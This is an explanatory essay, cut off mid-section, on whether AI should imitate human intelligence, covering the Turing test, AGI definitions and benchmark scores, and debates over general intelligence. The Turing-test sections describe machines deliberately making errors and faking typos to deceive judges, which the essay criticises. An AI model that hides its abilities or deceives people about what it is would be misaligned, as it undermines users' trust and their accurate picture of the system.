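# Should artificial intelligence aim to be human-like? Imitation, behaviour and success in an environment

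## What it means to aim at human-like intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines with abilities people associate with intelligence, such as holding a conversation or learning from experience. Its researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They found no standard definition, although many referred in some way to achieving goals in an environment. Humans are the most familiar example of intelligence, and much of the field has used them as a model to copy or as a yardstick. Critics call this habit anthropocentric because it treats humans as the measure of intelligence in general.

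The dispute mixes the practical question of what AI researchers should try to build with the conceptual question of what should count as intelligent. An engineer may want machines that behave like people, because people find such machines easy to work with, and still accept that a machine quite unlike a person could be intelligent.

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known way of judging machines by a human standard. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?", which Turing replaced with a game. He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd.

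The game begins with three people: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in another room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must say which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. They type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. Turing then replaced the original question with the question of whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

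Later in the paper, Turing described the game again, this time with a man in B's place, so that a machine competes against a man. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, distinguish a "gender test", in which the judge still looks for the woman, from a "species test", in which the judge looks for the human being. They see no need to interpret Turing's text as changing the rules, although his second description does change who plays B. By "the imitation game" or "the Turing test", most later writers mean the species test, a text conversation in which a judge must tell a machine from a person.

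Turing saw merit in the game because it separated intellectual capacities from physical ones. A machine needs no artificial skin to play, and the judge can still raise almost any subject. In one of his sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. A person adding by hand might take that long and make that mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise expose it.

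Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, compared with about 165,000 for the Manchester computer of 1950, would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore deceive the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time. Later summaries do not always report this forecast correctly. Hayes and Ford, for example, describe a machine that succeeds 70 per cent of the time in a ten-minute conversation, which doubles the length of the conversation and more than doubles the required rate of deception. Turing's standard for the game was the comparison with the man and the woman, and he offered his figures only as a prediction.

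Turing also raised the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play the game well. For Turing, then, success in the game is a sufficient sign of intelligence, and failure proves little. Treating the game as the definition of intelligence, or as the goal of the whole field, goes further than his reply. Hayes and Ford, however, read Turing as proposing a goal for research, and they report that some AI pioneers adopted it.

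### Human-like, human-level and superhuman

Human-like intelligence means thinking or behaving as people do, including their typical errors and hesitations, while human-level intelligence means performing as well as people do, by whatever means. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) points out that the two are logically independent and that writers on AI often use the terms interchangeably.

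School algebra can illustrate the difference between human-level and human-like intelligence. Suppose a program tries enormous numbers of rearrangements of each equation until one works, and gets as many answers right as a good pupil. It is human-level at algebra without being human-like. A program would be human-like but below human level if it dropped minus signs where pupils drop them, slowed down on the problems they find hard, and scored below the class average. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) give a similar pair of cases in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They add that a human-like system should also reproduce the spread of answers found in a population, because people often disagree.

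Superhuman performance is further along the same scale as human-level performance. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professional players of the board game Go, by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) reports that commentators found several of its moves highly surprising and that human players have since studied its games. The match score measures how well AlphaGo played, but not how closely its play, or the process behind it, resembled a person's.

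### Marr's three levels

Ying and colleagues look for resemblance to people in a system's judgements and errors, while Subasioglu and Subasioglu look for it in the processes that produce them. Both papers draw on the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that one must understand any machine that processes information at three levels, using a supermarket cash register as an example.

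The top level, which Marr called computational theory, concerns what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition.

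The middle level is the procedure, which consists of a way of representing the numbers and an algorithm, a step-by-step recipe for getting from input to output. With ordinary numerals, the recipe is to add the rightmost digits first and carry. Binary notation, in which thirty-seven becomes 100101, requires different steps for the same problem. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child who adds on paper from right to left may follow the same algorithm as the register, but with a brain instead of wires and transistors.

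The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a machine can match people at one level and differ at the others. Behavioural similarity, as Ying and colleagues call it, corresponds most closely to the top level, since it concerns which outputs follow from which inputs. "Mechanism" means the internal process that produces the behaviour, and it covers the two lower levels.

Marr also argued that errors can help reveal mechanism, because different algorithms for the same problem tend to fail in very different ways when they reach their limits or lack critical information. With Tomaso Poggio, he devised two algorithms for stereo vision, the matching of the images from the two eyes, based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception showed that the brain does not use the first and provided the best evidence that it uses something like the second. A shared pattern of mistakes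 is therefore some evidence of a shared procedure, and much stronger evidence than shared correct answers, which many procedures can produce.

### Four aims for AI

Marr wanted to explain vision, whereas Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig apply a related distinction to the aims of AI as a whole in *What Is AI?*, the opening section of the fourth edition of their textbook. They ask whether a research programme concerns thought or behaviour, and whether it measures success against human performance or against rationality, which they loosely define as doing the "right thing". The contrast implies only that human decisions are not always mathematically perfect. These two choices give four possible aims.

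- Acting humanly is the aim of the Turing test. A machine would need to handle language, store knowledge, reason and learn. A "total" Turing test, which involves objects and people in the real world, would add perception and robotics.
- Thinking humanly is the aim of cognitive modelling, which turns a theory of the human mind into a program. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did this with their General Problem Solver. They cared less about whether it solved problems correctly than about whether the order and timing of its steps matched those of people at work on the same problems.
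- Thinking rationally means drawing correct inferences. The tradition runs from Aristotle's syllogisms to modern logic, with probability theory for cases where knowledge is uncertain.
- Acting rationally means acting so as to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome under uncertainty. Inference is one way to do this, but a person who jerks a hand away from a hot stove also acts rationally, and does so without deliberation.

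Russell and Norvig judge that the rational-agent approach has prevailed through most of the field's history, though they add that perfect rationality demands too much computation in complex environments. They also recall that in the early days of AI, an author would show that an algorithm performed well on a task and conclude that it was a good model of human performance, or would argue that it performed well because it was a good model. Neither conclusion follows, because performing a task well is different from performing it as a human does, which is also why human-level does not imply human-like.

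### Agent, environment and reward

To judge whether something acts well, we need to know what is acting, what it acts on and what counts as success. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train systems by trial, error and reward, have a standard way to define these. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step the agent receives information about the state of the environment and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run.

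One of their examples is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

Suppose a search collects two cans on average and waiting collects one. Let β be the probability that a search on a low battery ends safely, with a reward of −3 if it doesn't. The expected reward from such a search is 2β − 3(1 − β), or 5β − 3, which is more than the 1 from waiting only if β is above 0.8. But this compares rewards over a single step. Recharging earns nothing immediately but makes the next search safe, so an agent that maximizes total reward may do best to recharge now.

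Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment where the agent's absolute control ends, which usually puts a robot's motors, arm and sensors in the environment. The agent is then a rule for choosing actions, and that rule can take any form. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) write the agent as π, a function that gives the probability of each possible next action given everything that has happened so far, and they allow π to be a computer program or a person pressing buttons. A person, a dog and a chess program can all be agents in this scheme without resembling one another.

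### Human or not, behaviour or mechanism

The choice of whether to take human beings as the model is separate from the choice of whether to look at behaviour or mechanism. The table lists at least one well-known position for each combination.

| | Human beings as the model | No human model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Turing's imitation game: conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence: expected success across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones |
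| Mechanism | Brain simulation, which copies the workings of the brain in a computer, and cognitive modelling, which copies the steps of human thought | Pei Wang's definition: adaptation to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources |

Wang, an AI researcher, belongs in the lower row because his definition describes a principle by which a system works. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) explains that adaptation, in Wang's sense, refers more to effort than to outcome, so an intelligent system may make full use of what it has and still fail. The right-hand column is wider than Russell and Norvig's "rational" because some definitions, like Wang's, rely on neither a human model nor a standard of best outcomes.

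The rows are less distinct in practice. Newell and Simon observed the behaviour of their program and of their human subjects to learn about the mechanism behind it. A cognitive modeller treats matching behaviour as evidence about the process inside, whereas a behavioural definition requires only that the behaviour match.

An argument against aiming at human-like intelligence need not support defining intelligence by behaviour, or vice versa. Hayes and Ford observe that a dog would never win an imitation game, yet plainly exhibits cognition. If they are right, this counts against human resemblance as the standard, but it leaves open whether to judge the dog by what it does or by what goes on in its brain. According to Ying and colleagues, the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could produce human-like outputs without any genuine cognitive processing. That objection applies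 to behavioural evidence in general, and so to Legg and Hutter's measure as well as Turing's game.

Researchers combine the claims in different ways. Legg and Hutter reject human-centred definitions as too limited and keep a behavioural one. Subasioglu and Subasioglu find definitions based on performance inadequate and take the organisation of human cognition as their blueprint. Wang's definition uses neither the human model nor the behavioural criterion.

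None of these positions on what counts as intelligent determines what to build. Ying and colleagues want AI evaluations to measure human-likeness in judgements of humour or moral permissibility, where the only standard of correctness is what people think, but not in proving theorems or predicting protein structures, where a system that reproduced human errors might be worse at the job.

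## The case for taking human intelligence as the target

There are four arguments for taking human intelligence as the target. The first is that people are the only agreed example of broad intelligence, which is a reason to aim for human-level ability. The other three are reasons to make systems human-like. People can predict human-like systems and work with them more easily, building them helps to explain the mind, and human responses are the only standard for some judgements, such as whether a joke is funny.

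### People as the only agreed example

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield wrote in 2023 that researchers hope to build it although "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*). In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) look to humans for guidance, as "the only existing example of general intelligence". Humans prove that one system can combine many abilities, and psychologists have spent more than a century identifying those abilities.

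Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) use research on people in the same way in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from the AI company Google DeepMind. They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of ten human faculties would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. But people are a single example, which shows only that their combination of abilities is possible, and some of those abilities may be unnecessary. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will not matter for artificial systems, and that such systems will have processes that people lack.

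### A definition built from tests of people

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed it by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it to some degree.

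The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is also an author of *A Definition of AGI*, lists 16 broad abilities in one version of the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues set aside six physical or sensory abilities and drew their ten from the rest. They left out smell, touch and bodily movement, among others, because they aimed to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

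Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. The table shows the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, two of OpenAI's large language models (neural networks trained to predict text that was mostly written by people).

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
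| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
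| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, simple sums, reaction times | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The 10 points for each ability are split among narrower ones. For on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. In one theory-of-mind problem, a shopper picks up a can of mouldy crisps, and the system must judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. For adaptation, the system must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards when told only whether each attempt was right. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the adaptation point.

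Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and let evaluators choose the best available tests for them. This makes the definition harder to satisfy just by training a model on one set of questions, but it also means two careful graders could reach different totals.

The most striking gap is in long-term memory storage, where neither model scored a point. A person can easily recall an address mentioned earlier in the day, or apply a format agreed last week. Users can work around this gap by giving a model a long record of earlier work each time, just as they can let it search for facts it does not recall reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality.

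In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. Their project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The score of 57 is for GPT-5, a 2025 model, and doesn't measure newer ones.

The total also depends on how one adds up the parts. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 while storing no new memories at all, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

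M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores for each ability, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. For two abilities with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean (the limit as p approaches 0) is 30, and the harmonic mean (p = −1) is 18. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. A single score of zero would make the result zero whenever p is 0 or below, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the final figures depend partly on that choice.

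### How AI companies define AGI

The leading AI companies also define AGI by comparison with people. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects several of their definitions. OpenAI's, from 2018, refers to "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind's, from 2025, requires only "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a criterion because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

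Fletcher and Khan ask which human these definitions refer to: the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average of everyone. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school, on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the AI system. They would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone. The profiles in their paper are hypothetical because good tests do not yet exist for faculties such as attention, learning and social cognition.

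Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. They would test the whole system, including any tools built into it, and acknowledge that this resembles saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Under their framework, a model that keeps good notes in an external file might do well on memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues would regard the file as a way of hiding a weakness.

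Shane Legg, whose universal intelligence measure does not refer to people, also co-wrote the DeepMind framework. The two projects are compatible, because a definition meant to cover any possible agent does not have to be the most practical way to track how existing systems compare with people.

Without an agreed definition, claims to have reached AGI are hard to assess. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of its GPT-6 Astra model, "I do think we're there." Neither specified a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

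### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Hendrycks and colleagues intend their tests to reveal whether AI systems have the same underlying narrow abilities as people. The tests must therefore be valid, which *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains as measuring what they are meant to measure. Psychologists check a test's validity on a sample of the population it is intended for. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object that the results of these checks do not carry over to language models. They compare giving such tests to language models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

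They make the objection precise with a simple model of how one test item relates to a hidden trait:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the score on the item, ξ is the level of the trait, and ε is random noise. The constant α is the item's baseline, and λ, the factor loading, is how strongly the score depends on the trait. Psychologists estimate α and λ from people's answers. If λ were large for people but close to zero for language models, a high score would be good evidence of the trait in a person and almost no evidence of it in a model. To compare the two groups, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that people and models with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores.

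Machine abilities may not fit together as human ones do. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. A single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical studies of people. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64 per cent for those from September 2024 onwards, although the later group contained only four models. Krakauer warns that newer models tend to be better at everything and that models share much of their training data, either of which could make scores rise together without any common mental capacity. Five benchmarks also cover far fewer abilities than CHC theory does, so the results justify caution about applying the theory to machines but do not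 rule it out.

Defenders' best answer is to limit their claim to performance. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes and take no position on how. If a system outperforms 80 per cent of people on a varied set of unfamiliar memory tasks, that result holds whatever happens inside the system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds a reason to still use the human list of abilities: psychologists drew it up before the dispute about AI, so nobody can quietly narrow it to the abilities at which a favoured system excels. The paper also notes that the list ensures breadth but does not test whether a system can transfer its abilities to new conditions, and that the weights and the adaptation of the tests to machines are recent choices.

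This answer justifies using the scores as records of performance. Sühr and colleagues have little objection to this use, since they accept that benchmarks can rank models. But the answer does not justify the stronger claim of Hendrycks and colleagues about underlying human abilities, or show that a machine will cope with unfamiliar situations as well as a person with the same scores. Researchers could gather evidence on the second point by checking whether low scores on a faculty predict failure at real tasks, as Burnell and colleagues expect. The two camps overlap somewhat, since Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both *A Definition of AGI* and the paper by Sühr and colleagues.

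### Easier to predict and work with

A machine could match people on all ten abilities and still be very hard to understand. Ying and colleagues argue that people cooperate by simulating what others are thinking and what they will do next. If an AI system reasons and behaves in human-like ways, its users can apply this skill to it, form an accurate picture of how it works, and spend less effort deciphering its behaviour. Summerfield makes the related point that people need machines to share their view of the world. A household robot would struggle to follow even simple instructions if it did not divide a kitchen into cups, handles and spills as its owner does.

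A system is easier to check if it makes the kinds of mistakes people make. If an assistant doing bookkeeping swaps two digits, as a tired clerk would, an experienced supervisor knows where to look. An assistant that adds perfectly but occasionally invents a supplier is harder to check, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. A system that merely sounds human could be worse still, because its manner would encourage users to expect human reasoning that is not there. The argument therefore supports human-like patterns of judgement and error, but not a human-like tone alone.

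Human-likeness is most useful for helping people predict systems whose behaviour is too varied to learn as a set of rules. People can predict what a lift will do, for example, without imagining that it thinks.

### Building models to understand the mind

Many cognitive scientists think a human-like machine is worth building because it tests a theory of how people think. Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman made an influential case for this approach in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). The neural networks of the time could match or beat people at some video games, but they learned very differently. One network played each game for about 924 hours, while the human player it was compared with practised for about two hours. Lake and his co-authors took such differences as clues to what the networks lacked, and argued that human-like learners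 need causal models of the world, an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and the ability to build new concepts out of familiar parts.

Tenenbaum is also an author of the paper by Ying and colleagues, which extends the argument to the era of large language models. They want researchers to compare models with people's errors and uncertainty as well as their correct answers. Their example is a photograph of a dress that became famous because people disagreed, often very confidently, about its colours. A program that reported the dress's true colour would be correct, but its answer would not help explain why human vision produces such different answers from one image, which is what a vision scientist wants to know.

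Ying and colleagues also point to a more practical use of such models, as stand-ins for people. Researchers have begun to explore using language models to simulate participants in social science, give feedback on pilot studies and test new products. For these purposes, a model wiser or more consistent than the people it represents would give misleading results.

This argument justifies a line of research but does little to show what AI as a whole should aim for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that AI research is no longer concerned with modelling human cognition. If they are right, most of the field has a different purpose, and a cognitive scientist's reasons for wanting human-like errors do not apply to it.

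### Judgements with no correct answer

Some questions, unlike those in arithmetic, have no right answer independent of how people respond. A joke that nobody could ever find funny, for example, is not funny. Ying and colleagues place humour, social appropriateness and moral permissibility in this group, and argue that grading a system against one official answer in these areas is "fundamentally misguided". In their study of nine benchmarks, people often disagreed with the official answers. Ying and colleagues propose comparing a system's responses with the whole range of human ones instead. If 60 per cent of people found a remark rude and 40 per cent did not, a human-like system would reflect that split rather than call the remark rude every time.

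The argument is stronger for humour than for morality. Many people believe that a majority can be wrong about what is permissible, and if they are right, a survey of moral opinion cannot settle the question. Morality also brings back the problem of which humans to use, because moral judgements vary between cultures and social groups. Ying and colleagues recognise this variation and want models to capture it, but a developer would still have to decide whose judgements a system should act on.

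They also say that copying human errors may be counterproductive in some tasks, including writing programs, proving theorems and predicting protein structures. Their recommendations may not apply to tests of abstract reasoning at the level of the best human experts either. They say it is still unclear which of the remaining tasks would benefit most from human-like AI.

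## The case that copying human intelligence is the wrong goal

Critics object to making AI human-like for different reasons. Some think it unnecessary, because a machine can be useful or intelligent without resembling a person. Some think the goal too narrow, because it leaves out abilities that people lack. Others think it harms research, because it leads people to undervalue good work or pursue badly defined projects. These objections need different evidence. For example, copying people could be unnecessary and still be a sensible way to begin.

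The critics also differ in what they oppose. In 1995 Hayes and Ford opposed the attempt to build human-like machines, with the imitation game as the test of success. Most newer critics oppose using human-level ability as a goal or a measure.

### Flaws in the imitation game

Hayes and Ford first criticise the design of the imitation game. Psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing, yet the machine wins the game when the judge finds no difference. That result could mean that there is no difference or that the judge asked the wrong questions. For example, the sociolinguist Robin Lakoff found that American women tend to use a wider range of colour words than men, so a woman might distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man would say red. A man pretending to be a woman could fool a judge who did not know this and fail against one who did. Researchers may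 always find more such differences, so the game has no stable endpoint. Deciding which questions matter also requires a view of what intelligence is, and Turing hoped to avoid that argument.

Judges' expectations change too. When Eliza, an early conversation program, first appeared, some people found it quite human-like. By the time of the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's game, judges recognised many programs as soon as they resembled Eliza even slightly. Some judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she produced long, well-written paragraphs of information. Experimenters can limit these problems by deciding in advance who the judges are, how long they talk and how small a difference matters. But the result then applies only to those conditions, so it supports a much weaker claim than saying the machine is intelligent.

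The next objection is that the game does not measure partial progress. A man who failed to seem feminine in 10 per cent of what he said would almost always lose, so Hayes and Ford conclude that the game can test only for complete success. This is an overstatement, because the share of judges a machine deceives can rise gradually, and Turing expressed his own forecast as such a share. That share is still a poor guide for research, because it does not show which ability the machine lacks. A programmer could double the accuracy of a machine's vision without changing how many judges it deceives in a text conversation.

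The game also rewards deception. To win, a machine must hide any inhuman talents, monitor the impression it makes and persuade the judge that its human opponent is the machine. One winner of the Loebner competition sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford say that this goal would produce "an artificial con artist". They argue that a machine could talk like a person because it thinks like one or because it has worked out what will convince a judge, and that the game encourages its builders to aim for the second.

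Hayes and Ford argue that defining AI by its resemblance to humans does harm mainly by leading the field to disown its successes. Expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge within one subject, were very successful as a technology, yet people called them "brittle" because they worked only in their intended domain. Few people would make that complaint about any other machine. Manufacturers had also put AI techniques into cameras, photocopiers and battery chargers, usually without advertising them as intelligent. Frederick Allen nevertheless wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1994 that traditional AI was "a backwater at best" and that nobody had designed a program that could converse convincingly on even one subject. Hayes and Ford reply that Allen was right only if the goal was to pass the Turing test.

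These examples are good evidence that the human standard damaged AI's reputation, but weaker evidence that it slowed the work, since engineers built the products anyway. Hayes and Ford also claim that a truly human-like program would be nearly useless, because there are already plenty of people. They overlook uses that depend on resemblance to people, such as standing in for the participants in a pilot study.

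### The flight analogy

Hayes and Ford support their case with the history of flight. For centuries, inventors modelled flying machines on birds. Nobody knew how birds flew, so they copied whatever might matter, including beaks and feathers. Flapping wings appear in Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks and in a textbook on aeroplane design from 1911. Otto Lilienthal's gliders had wings and tails based on bird anatomy. Hayes and Ford think this made sense at the time, because when people know almost nothing about how something works, copying it can at least help them find out which features are essential.

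In their account, progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and pursued separate functional goals. The Wright brothers separated the problems of power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and control of pitch (the nose moving up and down) and yaw (the nose moving from side to side). They solved these one at a time, using box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins, which have no counterpart in birds.

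Working aircraft then gave scientists something to experiment on, and aerodynamics advanced quickly. Experiments with artificial flyers led to the airfoil, the cross-sectional shape that helps a wing produce lift. A real bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest the idea, but people who already understood airfoils could recognise one in a gull's wing. Engineers therefore helped explain bird flight after they had given up copying it. Hayes and Ford see the same thing happening in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers have successfully applied computational ideas from AI.

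Aeroplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubt that one will ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. They write that "No aircraft will pass the Turing Test for flight," but nobody thinks aviation has failed because of this.

The flight analogy is good evidence that engineers can match an animal's achievement without copying the animal, so AI may not need to resemble humans. It is less helpful for deciding when to stop copying. If copying suited inventors who did not understand flight, someone who favours human-like AI can say that it also suits researchers who do not yet understand intelligence. Large language models also show that imitating human text can be useful even when the aim is not to resemble humans.

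A more serious difference is that people agree on what counts as flying. The Wright brothers could see whether a machine left the ground, how far it travelled and whether the pilot could steer it, so they could tell that lift and stability were the right problems to solve. Intelligence has no such agreed measure; Legg and Hutter collected about 70 definitions of it. Researchers who give up the human model must therefore choose another definition before they can divide intelligence into parts.

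Hayes and Ford do not define intelligence. They call AI "the engineering of cognition" and expect it to produce things that think, see, plan or argue in ways useful to people. They accept that the meaning of "cognitive" will change, as the meaning of "energy" did in physics, and say that this ultimately doesn't matter. They are right about single tools, since the builders of a translation program can measure the quality of its translations without defining intelligence. But a researcher who wants to say that one system is more intelligent than another, or to build a system with general intelligence, needs a measure that applies across tasks.

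### Whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the term really means human-level intelligence, that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that its apparent generality is an illusion. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, developed the argument two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

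Goldfeder and colleagues examine two reasons for calling people general. One is that an average educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They say both arguments are circular, because anyone who defines generality by what people do will conclude that people are general. In their view, evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and people feel general because they do not notice the tasks they cannot do.

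Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He represents the limit of human adaptation to chess, yet modern programs play far better and are not particularly hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. According to LeCun, this is because choosing a move well requires exploring a branching tree of possible continuations, and people have too little memory to do this on a large scale. Walking, on the other hand, feels easy to people but has been hard for computers, a contrast that AI researchers call Moravec's paradox.

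Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He calls a system general if its architecture could in theory, with enough data, learn "anything computable given enough time and memory". He regards human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, the idealised computers that can carry out any computation. The Decoder reports that he found it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

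Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they understand the distinction and that people are general in neither sense. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sets of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Almost every rule that assigns a yes or a no to each of these sets has no description much shorter than the full list of assignments, so nobody could ever learn it.

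No computer could store that list either. If being unable to store it makes people specialists, then every possible machine is a specialist too, and the argument doesn't count against human intelligence in particular. Chess is a better example because it is a real task at which machines outperform people. But it is evidence of how well people perform rather than how many kinds of task they can learn, which is what Hassabis means by generality. Hassabis's point about inventing chess also has a weakness, since people naturally invent games that people can play.

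Part of the dispute is about words. A commenter in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that LeCun expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, and that most people would call this AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter a great deal when they name the goal of a field. If researchers believe that human intelligence is general, they may treat imitating people as the final goal and overlook valuable tasks that people do badly or cannot do, such as reasoning about statistics with very many variables.

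This argument supports the conclusion that human-like intelligence is too narrow a goal, at least if researchers treat it as a limit. The argument is weaker against definitions that treat human ability as a minimum, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, which allows a system to do more than people can.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which emphasises how quickly a system learns. This goal includes tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility". They don't define the term, but they mention economic value and social agreement as possible meanings. Under either meaning, people would still decide which tasks matter, even if human performance were no longer the standard.

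### The No Free Lunch theorems

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the No Free Lunch theorems to argue that true generality is impossible. David Wolpert and others proved these theorems in the 1990s. They show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average, and so do all search algorithms (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*).

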